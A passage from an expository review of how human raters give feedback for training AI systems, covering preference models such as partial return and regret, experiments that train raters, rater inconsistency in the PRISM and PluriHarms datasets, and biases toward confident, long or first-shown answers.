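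Forgetting an objective amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If the ski customer forgets about slope quality, trip A drops from 75 points to 40. Trip B stays at 65 because it has the worst slopes, which earned it no points. The customer now prefers B by 25 points instead of A by 10.

People are less likely to forget an objective when a choice task displays every attribute. But a chatbot answer doesn't come with a table of its attributes, so a rater has to remember that accuracy, completeness and tone all matter. Collecting more ratings won't help if most raters forget the same thing, such as checking a source. Bond and colleagues did not test whether seeing a complete list of objectives changes people's choices, so it is uncertain how often being reminded of a forgotten objective would change a rater's answer.

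Researchers can help people remember their objectives without listing every one. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people came up with more objectives, of no lower quality, when they either saw the names of general categories or were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Examples of objectives helped less. Categories and challenges also let people produce the objectives themselves, so the researcher has less influence on what they say.

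A long list can also lead people to count the same thing twice. Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. A student who wants knowledge only to earn more should not give weight to both knowledge and salary. The researchers didn't separate the two kinds, because the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. A list that mixes them could encourage people to value an indirect measure as if it mattered in itself, as they do with proxy attributes.

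### Matching the help to the mistake

In the earlier example of anchoring, the customer said that trip A would be as good as trip B at $588, when the right answer was $683. After a lesson on anchoring, the customer would know to adjust further, but not how much further. An answer of $750 would be $67 too high, so the lesson would have replaced one bias with another. A list of attributes probably wouldn't help either, because the customer hasn't forgotten the slopes or the snow. Huber's students had every attribute in front of them and still gave too much weight to the one they filled in.

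Practice with correct answers shows people how far to adjust, which is why a standard is more useful than a warning. It still may not be enough, because Huber's students had practised this way and showed the bias anyway. There is little reason to expect a general lesson about anchoring to do better.

A list of possible objectives is more promising when raters have overlooked some of their own. People can't learn from a lesson about biases which of their own objectives they have missed, and a standard would replace their objectives with someone else's. But when raters disagree about what "helpful" means, a list of possible meanings won't resolve the disagreement. They would need either a shared definition or a separate question about each meaning.

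Reminders may also create a bias, because a list gives a trivial objective as much space as a vital one. Huber's students treated the leading attributes as too similar in importance even with the bars in view. Someone who sees only a list of names has even less information about importance, so they might weigh the objectives too equally even if they overlook fewer of them.

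## Teaching people the preference model an algorithm assumes

Frame-of-reference training teaches supervisors what good work looks like. A developer can also leave people's idea of good and bad alone and teach them only how to turn it into an answer. Every algorithm that learns from preferences assumes a rule for this step, called its preference model, and misinterprets answers that follow a different rule. Researchers have usually responded by looking for a model that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes they do.

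### Judging behaviour that stops halfway

The choice of preference model matters most for systems that act in many steps, such as robots. Raters compare segments, which are short clips of a system's behaviour. Each segment is a sequence of states (where the system is) and actions (what it does), and it often ends before the task does. A rater can judge a segment by what happens during it or by the state the system is in at the end.

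Partial return counts only what happened during the clip. It is the sum of the rewards rₜ at each step t:

partial return = Σ rₜ

Most algorithms assume that raters compare partial returns, so these take the place of r(A) and r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Regret measures how far the system's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(sₜ) is the highest total reward expected from state sₜ onwards. Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the total reward expected from taking action aₜ in that state and then acting as well as possible. Each action adds V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) to a segment's regret, so the best action adds nothing. Raters who follow this model tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

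Change in expected return compares the system's prospects before and after the clip, and includes what it collected on the way:

change in expected return = Σ rₜ + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Suppose the van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for driving onto a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Coins stay in place, so the van can collect the same one again. The van starts five moves from the goal, with a coin on the cell behind it. Driving straight to the goal gives the highest score, 50 − 5 = 45 points. In one clip, the van drives onto the coin, returns to the start and drives onto the coin again. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal.

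| | Coin clip | Goal clip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each move | 0, −1, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn afterwards | 44 | 48 |
| Partial return plus future earnings | 43 | 45 |
| Regret (45 minus the line above) | 2 | 0 |

If β is 1, the partial return model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the coin clip, while the regret model predicts that 88% will prefer the goal clip.

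In a game without chance, change in expected return is regret with a minus sign, here −2 and 0. When chance is involved, the two measures can differ. For example, a player might choose between a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability and a safe option worth nothing. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so taking it is the better decision and has a regret of 0 even when it loses, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. But the change in expected return is −10.5 for a lost gamble and −0.5 for playing safe. Someone who judges decisions will therefore prefer the lost gamble, while someone who judges outcomes will prefer the safe option.

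### Which model people follow without instructions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does. One of their examples compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash hasn't happened yet, but few people would call it the better driving.

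They tested this with the delivery game. Participants learned the rules by playing, with points presented as dollars, and then compared pairs of clips. The analysis covered 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57.

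These losses mean that the partial return model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Pairs with the same difference in partial return provide stronger evidence. If people considered only partial return, nothing else about these clips should have affected their answers, but the answers still correlated with how much the van's prospects had improved.

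Knox and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the answers. With small amounts of data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With larger amounts, both models always did, but the partial return model did so only with a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

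The paper also suggested that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface could influence which they judge. The later experiments tested this idea.

### Showing people the score

In all their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught participants the rules and point values of a game, so they knew which values people were supposed to apply, as in Huber and colleagues' agent task. The learning algorithm received only the participants' answers. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers, found the best strategy under that function, and scored the strategy by the game's real rules. They called a result near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from random to perfect play.

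The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the target model, which is the model the researchers wanted people to follow. The significance levels come from a separate test of how much probability the target model assigned to the answers. The last column compares how often the learned reward function produced near-optimal play with the rate for the control group.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Significance | Near-optimal play |
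|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 | More often |
| Score shown | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | None | More often |
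| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 | More often |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | None | More often |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | None | More often |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | None | Mixed |

In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, 43 saw its regret under the name "opportunity cost", and a control group of 42 saw neither. Participants were asked "Which shows better behavior?" and were not told to use the numbers, but agreement with each target model still rose to about 75%.

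This was a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the correct scores would not need to ask people for them. The size of the effect is also hard to judge. A second round of data collection added comparisons in which one clip ended early, for example because the van reached the goal. These made up 46% of the data in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. They are especially useful for learning with partial return, so they could account for some of the improvement in the learned reward function. They may also have been easier to judge. In the later experiments, every group compared the same pairs.

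People don't always defer to a displayed score. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward to help them decide close calls. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most preferred the clip with the lower total, because efficient behaviour can look clumsy. Participants in the delivery game had just learned that the score was what mattered, which may be why they relied on it more.

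### Training people to compute it

In the second experiment, ten people learned to compare partial returns, ten learned to compare regret and ten received no such training. To avoid jargon, the researchers called partial return the "score so far". Participants calculated it for three clips and received feedback. They then judged six pairs in their own way, read a worked example, and judged six more pairs with feedback. Finally, they learned what not to do, such as picking a path because the van might score well later, and practised on another six pairs.

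The regret group learned to add the score so far to the most the van could still earn, and to prefer the clip with the higher sum. In the earlier example, this means comparing 43 with 45. Both clips in a pair started from the same place, so the clip with the higher sum has the lower regret.

Everyone then judged 50 pairs without feedback. The training groups were now asked which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the control group was asked which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of asking people to compare a particular number.

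Training significantly improved how well people's preferences fit both models. Training on the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often. But training on the partial-return model made reward learning worse, even though it brought people's preferences closer to the model the algorithm assumed.

This is probably because partial returns leave out information the algorithm needs. Suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every move. Both clips in the example last three moves, so each gains 6 points and the difference between them stays the same. A rater who compares partial returns would therefore give the same answer as before. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the van scores highest by driving around forever without reaching the goal.

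A comparison can rule out this mistake only if one clip ends earlier than the other, because the shorter clip then gains fewer points. Just 72 of the 500 pairs met this condition. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the goal early, learning with partial return improved for all groups. This supports their explanation, though they had to use the true reward function to produce the artificial answers.

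An algorithm that assumed partial return did learn good reward functions from the people trained on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests why. If raters compare regret, the algorithm learns how much worse each action is than the best one and uses that as the reward. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number, so a system that maximises these rewards still picks the best action at each step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

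A developer would usually have to train raters on a practice task, because the correct answers for the real one are unknown. The third experiment therefore taught people to judge clips of the van and then tested them on a game about a spaceship, which had different point values. Each group again had ten people. Partial-return training carried over well, but regret training did not change the fit.

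Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game were too tiring. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The difference was significant, but 2.4 is still close to the easy end. The regret group was also less confident in its ability to work out the answer, averaging 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

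Another explanation is that there was little left to improve. The untrained group already agreed with the regret model 73% of the time, while people tested on the game they had trained on reached only 75%. Regret may come naturally to people as an impression of good or bad play, and encouraging this impression might be better than teaching the arithmetic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose this as future work.

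Regret training led to better reward functions in the spaceship game, even though the fit had not improved. The researchers count this as a success, but it could be due to chance. They repeatedly divided the same ten people's answers into smaller sets, which don't provide independent evidence.

### Changing only the question

A new question costs a developer almost nothing. In the fourth experiment, three groups of nine people received identical instructions about the delivery game and then one of these questions:

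- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. The question about decisions had no significant effect on the fit to regret, perhaps because people asked a neutral question already think about decisions. Even after the question about outcomes, people agreed with partial return less often (65%) than the control group agreed with regret (70%). Both new questions led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral one.

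The fifth experiment added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision when the van is far from the goal and a bad one when it is close, but because the destination is random, a good decision can have a bad result. The researchers asked ten people which path reflected better decision-making and another ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped the second question would make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. A control group of ten received the neutral question.

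Neither question significantly improved the fit to the preference model it targeted. The one meant to encourage judgements by change in expected return significantly moved people, but towards the regret model. Perhaps the words "to start with" led them to think of the path as a first decision rather than as a result. The effect may also be due to chance, since the study ran many comparisons. The learned reward function still improved when the algorithm assumed change in expected return. The question about decisions helped only with larger amounts of data.

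Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings by proposing candidates and voting on them, so better wordings may exist. The unintended shift shows that a developer cannot tell from the wording alone which preference model people will follow, and needs to test the wording on a task with known values.

### Conforming to a model is different from being unbiased

A rater can be entirely right about which clip is better and still mislead the algorithm. Suppose that someone prefers the goal clip in the earlier example because it brings the van closer to the goal. Let m be the reward for an ordinary move and c the reward for a move onto a coin. The goal clip contains three ordinary moves, while the coin clip contains one ordinary move and two moves onto a coin. An algorithm that assumes partial return concludes that

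3m > 2c + m, and therefore m > c

The algorithm learns that coins make a move worse. The rater's judgement was unbiased, but the algorithm treated it as an answer to a different question.

A biased rater's answers can also fit the partial return model exactly. Someone who dreads roadblocks far more than they would on reflection can add up their distorted values without a mistake, and the algorithm will then learn the exaggerated dread. In terms of Huber and colleagues' three stages, this kind of training helps people express their trade-offs in the form the algorithm expects but doesn't correct the trade-offs.

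A better fit therefore shows only that the algorithm will decode the answers more faithfully, not that the feedback has become more accurate. If the answers leave out necessary information, as they did after partial-return training, even a perfect fit can produce a bad result.

Different questions can also provide different information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting one set of answers about outcomes and another about decisions. For a lottery, the first would show that winning is better than losing, and the second that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could use both sets, provided that each answer was labelled with the question it belonged to.

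### How much weight the experiments can bear

Four of the five experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treat each comparison as independent, although each person answered about 50. A misunderstanding of the task or an unusual strategy will affect all of a person's answers. Even a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person would nearly double the margin of error. The 22-point gain from partial-return training would still be clear, but the 7-point gain from regret training and the 10-point gain from the new question would not.

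The researchers also excluded anyone who did badly on a test of the rules, or who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, the worst possible outcome, to one in which it did not. More than half of the 60 participants in the first question experiment failed these checks. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of the 11 in the regret group. Regret training may have taught people the game as well as the model. Whatever the reason, these uneven exclusions meant that the remaining groups were no longer strictly random samples of the same population.

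Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions did not work only by teaching people the point values more thoroughly. They point out that everyone in the analysis had passed a test of the rules, and that a group with a better grasp of the values should have fitted both models better than the other groups did. Instead, the people trained on partial return had the best fit to partial return and the worst fit to regret. This argument is convincing for partial return but less so for regret, where the improvement was small and far fewer people were excluded.

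A more serious limitation is that participants learned what to value before they answered. Real raters bring their own values, which may be incomplete or change with the question. The researchers needed a known reward function to measure their results, though the algorithm never had access to it. The spaceship experiment changed the game after the training, but participants still learned the new point values before they answered. The experiments did not test whether raters with half-formed opinions would respond to the training in the same way.

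The games were also simple, with clips of about three moves on a small grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend testing the approach on robots. They note that most feedback on language models concerns single responses, where the differences between preference models largely disappear. They expect the method to matter more when raters judge long sequences of steps.

### What raters believe the system can do

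V\* and Q\* both assume that the system will act as well as possible after the clip ends. A rater may not share this assumption. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two roads to the same destination, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long, safe one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if training leaves the car prone to swerving, a rater who prefers the short road is teaching it to take a route where it could go off the cliff.

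They propose a belief-based preference model, which has the same form as the regret model but replaces perfect behaviour with whatever the rater expects of the system. The best expectation for a rater to have is one that leads to the best system the training can actually produce. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the system's total expected reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 2 points, the loss could reach 20 points. This is a worst case, in which the system makes the same mistake over and over. The proof also assumes error-free answers and a simple task in which learning about one state doesn't affect behaviour in others.

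Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters who judged a robot on a grid with dangerous cliffs. The robot moved at random some of the time, and the raters could be right or wrong about how often. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Raters' assumption | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% random | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
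| 30% random | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% random | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns, but with 10% random moves, raters who assumed a perfect robot did better than those who knew the truth. Overestimating the robot also did less harm here than underestimating it. Raters who wrongly assumed a perfect robot lost about 1 point when half of the moves were random, while those who assumed 50% random moves for a perfect robot lost more than 4. On a grid with a more dangerous route, overestimating the robot could be the worse mistake.

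The researchers also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. They recruited 259 participants to compare videos of a self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car always drove legally but either saved time or drove more cautiously.

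After exclusions, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have given the more cautious answers about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

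The crash video may have made people more cautious about driving in general, which would make the effect less specific than the theory requires. However, participants who saw the crash also described the car's abilities in more worried terms when asked what it still needed to learn. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, which could have distorted the comparison if the videos changed how confident people were. The study also did not train a car on the preferences.

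Raters can be wrong about the world as well as about the system. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes that the robot will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, if it leaves the grid on the left will prefer a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that assumes raters choose by regret, and whose model of the grid correctly treats the left side as a dead end, will infer that the rater values being on the left.

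Their solution is to change the algorithm instead of the rater. It assumes that people add the rewards in a clip to their own estimate of what will follow:

bootstrapped return = Σ rₜ + V(end)

Here V is the rater's estimate, which may be wrong, whereas the regret model assumes it is correct. The algorithm learns V and the rewards separately, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a false belief and still recover the goal of finding the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if people's preferences between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine. The formula also covers people who ignore the future, for whom V is zero everywhere. Unlike training, this approach doesn't have to succeed in teaching each rater, but the algorithm has more to estimate from the same answers.

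### Is this a way of steering people?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their survey gives some evidence that the training did this. People in the partial-return group learned to apply a rule without being persuaded by it. After training, they rated how often they agreed with the rule at only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 in the regret group. However, the researchers did not measure anyone's values before and after the training. They also supplied the values used in the game, so participants had little reason to defend them.

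The low agreement is also a problem because someone who follows a rule they disagree with is no longer telling the developer which behaviour they prefer. Their answer is useful only if the algorithm accounts for the rule they followed, and a developer who later treats the same data as people's overall judgement will misrepresent them. With the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", raters at least know what they are judging, whereas a rule about which path is "better" requires them to use a definition they may reject.

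Showing people what a system can do raises a similar concern, because a developer could select videos that make it look safer than it is. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing raters from manipulating them by whether the examples represent the system's actual behaviour. They recommend sampling demonstrations from the current system without filtering out its failures. By this standard, a crash video would be fair if the car often crashes but misleading if it almost never does.

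## Biases and inconsistency in feedback on language models

Unlike the participants in the delivery game, raters who judge language models usually have no point values to go by. They may have no opinion on some questions, but most feedback tasks require an answer anyway.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their two answers on several political issues were largely unrelated. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People who have no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the feedback in RLHF also consists of non-attitudes.

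Raters' answers can be divided into four types, which developers should treat differently. Non-attitudes contain no information about values, so developers should drop them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences, which people form while answering, contain some information, but a better question would make it more reliable. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the process, such as a rater misreading an answer or misunderstanding the scale, and developers should address them by improving the task or using more careful raters. Genuine preferences reflect what the rater cares about, even if the rater's view isn't fully settled, and developers can train on them.

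### Scoring the same thing twice

Someone who scores an answer at 50 out of 100 may think it mediocre or may have no view of it. One way to tell is to have the same person score it again, but few feedback datasets contain repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that nearly do. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

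To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning should get a similarity close to 1. The researchers kept pairs rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart.

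By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the rate for each rater separately, the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The two PRISM figures seem to conflict, most likely because they come from different sets of pairs. In an appendix, the researchers count 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% fits this larger pool. The figures could also differ because a pooled rate counts every pair once, while a median counts every rater once. For example, if one rater is inconsistent on 8 of 80 pairs and two others on 3 of 5 each, the pooled rate is 16% and the median is 60%.

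The same seems to be true of the average difference of 23.7 points that they report next to the 19.9%. If only 136 of the 683 pairs were at least 15 points apart, those 136 would have to differ by more than 58 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7.

Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves, because the search matched prompts and not replies. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater scored two different replies to the same prompt, and liking one more than the other is not inconsistent. The larger pool may consist mostly of such pairs.

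The PluriHarms rate of 35.7% has a similar problem. Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to count, and the researchers themselves judged that four of these differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The average scores were 28 and 51. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher had noticed a real difference, but still added to the 35.7%.

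The appendix classifies 106 such judgements as consistent because the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. (The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the counts.) So the researchers themselves considered the judgements reasonable in about 44% of the 240 supposedly inconsistent pairs.

### The 44 exact repeats

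The cleanest evidence of inconsistency comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

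Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into their four types:

| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

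The close relationship between content and type, which they take as evidence that the types are meaningful, follows largely from how they sorted the cases. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, decided that nobody could about a greeting, and so classified conflicting scores for greetings as non-attitudes. The scores don't rule out other explanations. For example, a rater might sincerely find a greeting cold after reading a much warmer one.

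The percentages also describe only the repeats on which people disagreed with themselves. The 44 cases don't show how many other repeats got nearly the same score both times, so 57% is not an estimate of how much feedback, or even repeated feedback, consists of non-attitudes.

### The same request in different words

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contain what the researchers consider the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 judgements of these pairs, the same rater scored the two versions more than 30 points apart.

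| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. On average, the wording that mentions ignoring alarms scored about 15 points higher. This difference counts as a bias because it goes in one direction. The app prompts produced almost as many large differences, but these went in both directions and cancelled out.

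Ghafouri and colleagues attribute all these differences to the wording, but nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so some may be ordinary instability that would have appeared anyway. This is particularly likely for the app prompts, since neither wording was rated more harmful overall. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent. There were only three pairs, so the 16.7% depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the dataset. A follow-up survey with only 15 participants adds little.

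### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

The most widely quotable claim in the paper is that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

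inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the overall judgement towards leniency, rather than being random noise.

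This conclusion holds only if the ratio measures inconsistency. A rater who gives every question about weapons a 90 gets a ratio of 0. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the history of weapons and 90 to a request for building instructions gets a much higher ratio, but is judging more carefully. The result may show only that raters who react to the topic are stricter than raters who judge each request separately.

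To see how this affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, since 28 is about that share of 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts. Close calls would also change between two random draws of five from the same group, so without that baseline it is hard to say how many of the 17 changes inconsistency caused.

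Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio among 97 raters. A developer who wants consistent raters would therefore have to test them rather than select them by background.

### Objections and consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on better statistical models to handle all of this, for example by estimating a separate reliability for each rater. They say the extra parameters would blur the practical distinction between answers that depend on the wording, which can still be useful if the wording stays the same, and non-attitudes, which are useless under any wording. This argument is good, but their other one, that the errors lean towards leniency, is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

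A simpler objection is that these raters weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording. But people probably pay less attention to greetings than to political questions, so inattention would vary with content too. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since a careless score for a greeting and a non-attitude call for the same response.

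Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much their findings matter in practice. They didn't train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters' data, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

Checking for inconsistency is cheap. One proposal is to show each rater 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In its example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers can also vary the wording of a question or show the same two answers in reverse order.

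They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify people who answer at random but not to rank the others. A rater who agrees with themselves 80% of the time in the long run could easily give the same answer on 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

A consistency check also can't detect a mistake that a rater makes every time. Someone who always prefers the more confident of two answers, right or wrong, would pass all of these tests.

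### Answers that sound confident

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this mistake with language models of the time, such as Falcon and Llama 2. Hosking and colleagues first asked which errors lower the overall score people give an answer. One group of raters checked 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten types of error. A separate group scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they chose.

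Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less. People may still care about accuracy, since checking a fact takes far more work than noticing a refusal. The analysis covers only errors that raters noticed.

Raters also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. The researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Personnel psychologists find the same halo effect in supervisors' ratings.

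In a second experiment with 1,500 texts, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors of each type. Raters missed some factual errors in ordinary texts, more in assertive ones, and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but raters thought they contained more.

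Complex language did not have this effect. Raters found about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, although the researchers counted fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they counted the errors, so their counts aren't perfectly neutral. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the reported correlation between assertiveness and overall quality, which was 0.68 (0.53 for complexity). Confident answers may get higher scores because they sound confident, or because models sound more confident when they have something useful to say. People may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

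If people reward confidence, training on their feedback should make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this. Answers from Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from other models, but the models also differed in many other ways. Answers from one of the other models, Command 52B, combined high quality scores with relatively little assertiveness, so answers don't need a confident tone to be rated highly.

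### Length and order

A bias toward longer answers is hard to measure because the extra words may add information. Preferring a longer answer is a bias only if people do so even when the extra text adds nothing. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference partly to a wordy, chatty style. But people usually did not prefer ChatGPT's answers, which also differed from the human ones in content and tone. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to pad an answer without changing what it says.

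The order in which people see two options can also affect which one they choose. In the Swedish study of medical projects, 61% picked the first of two identical projects. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this is equivalent to adding 0.45 to the reward of the first option, enough to cancel a real advantage of the same size for the second. The effect may be smaller for chatbot answers, which differ in more obvious ways. If one model's answers always come first, the effect favours that model. Shuffling the order for every comparison stops it from favouring either answer overall.

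AI judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters, are also known to favor longer answers or answers in a particular position. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these preferences as faults specific to language models. We can't use findings about AI judges to estimate how strong either preference is in people.

### Raters who know that they are training an AI

People's answers can also depend on what they think the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject an offer of $1 out of $6 because it is unfair, even though doing so costs them a dollar.

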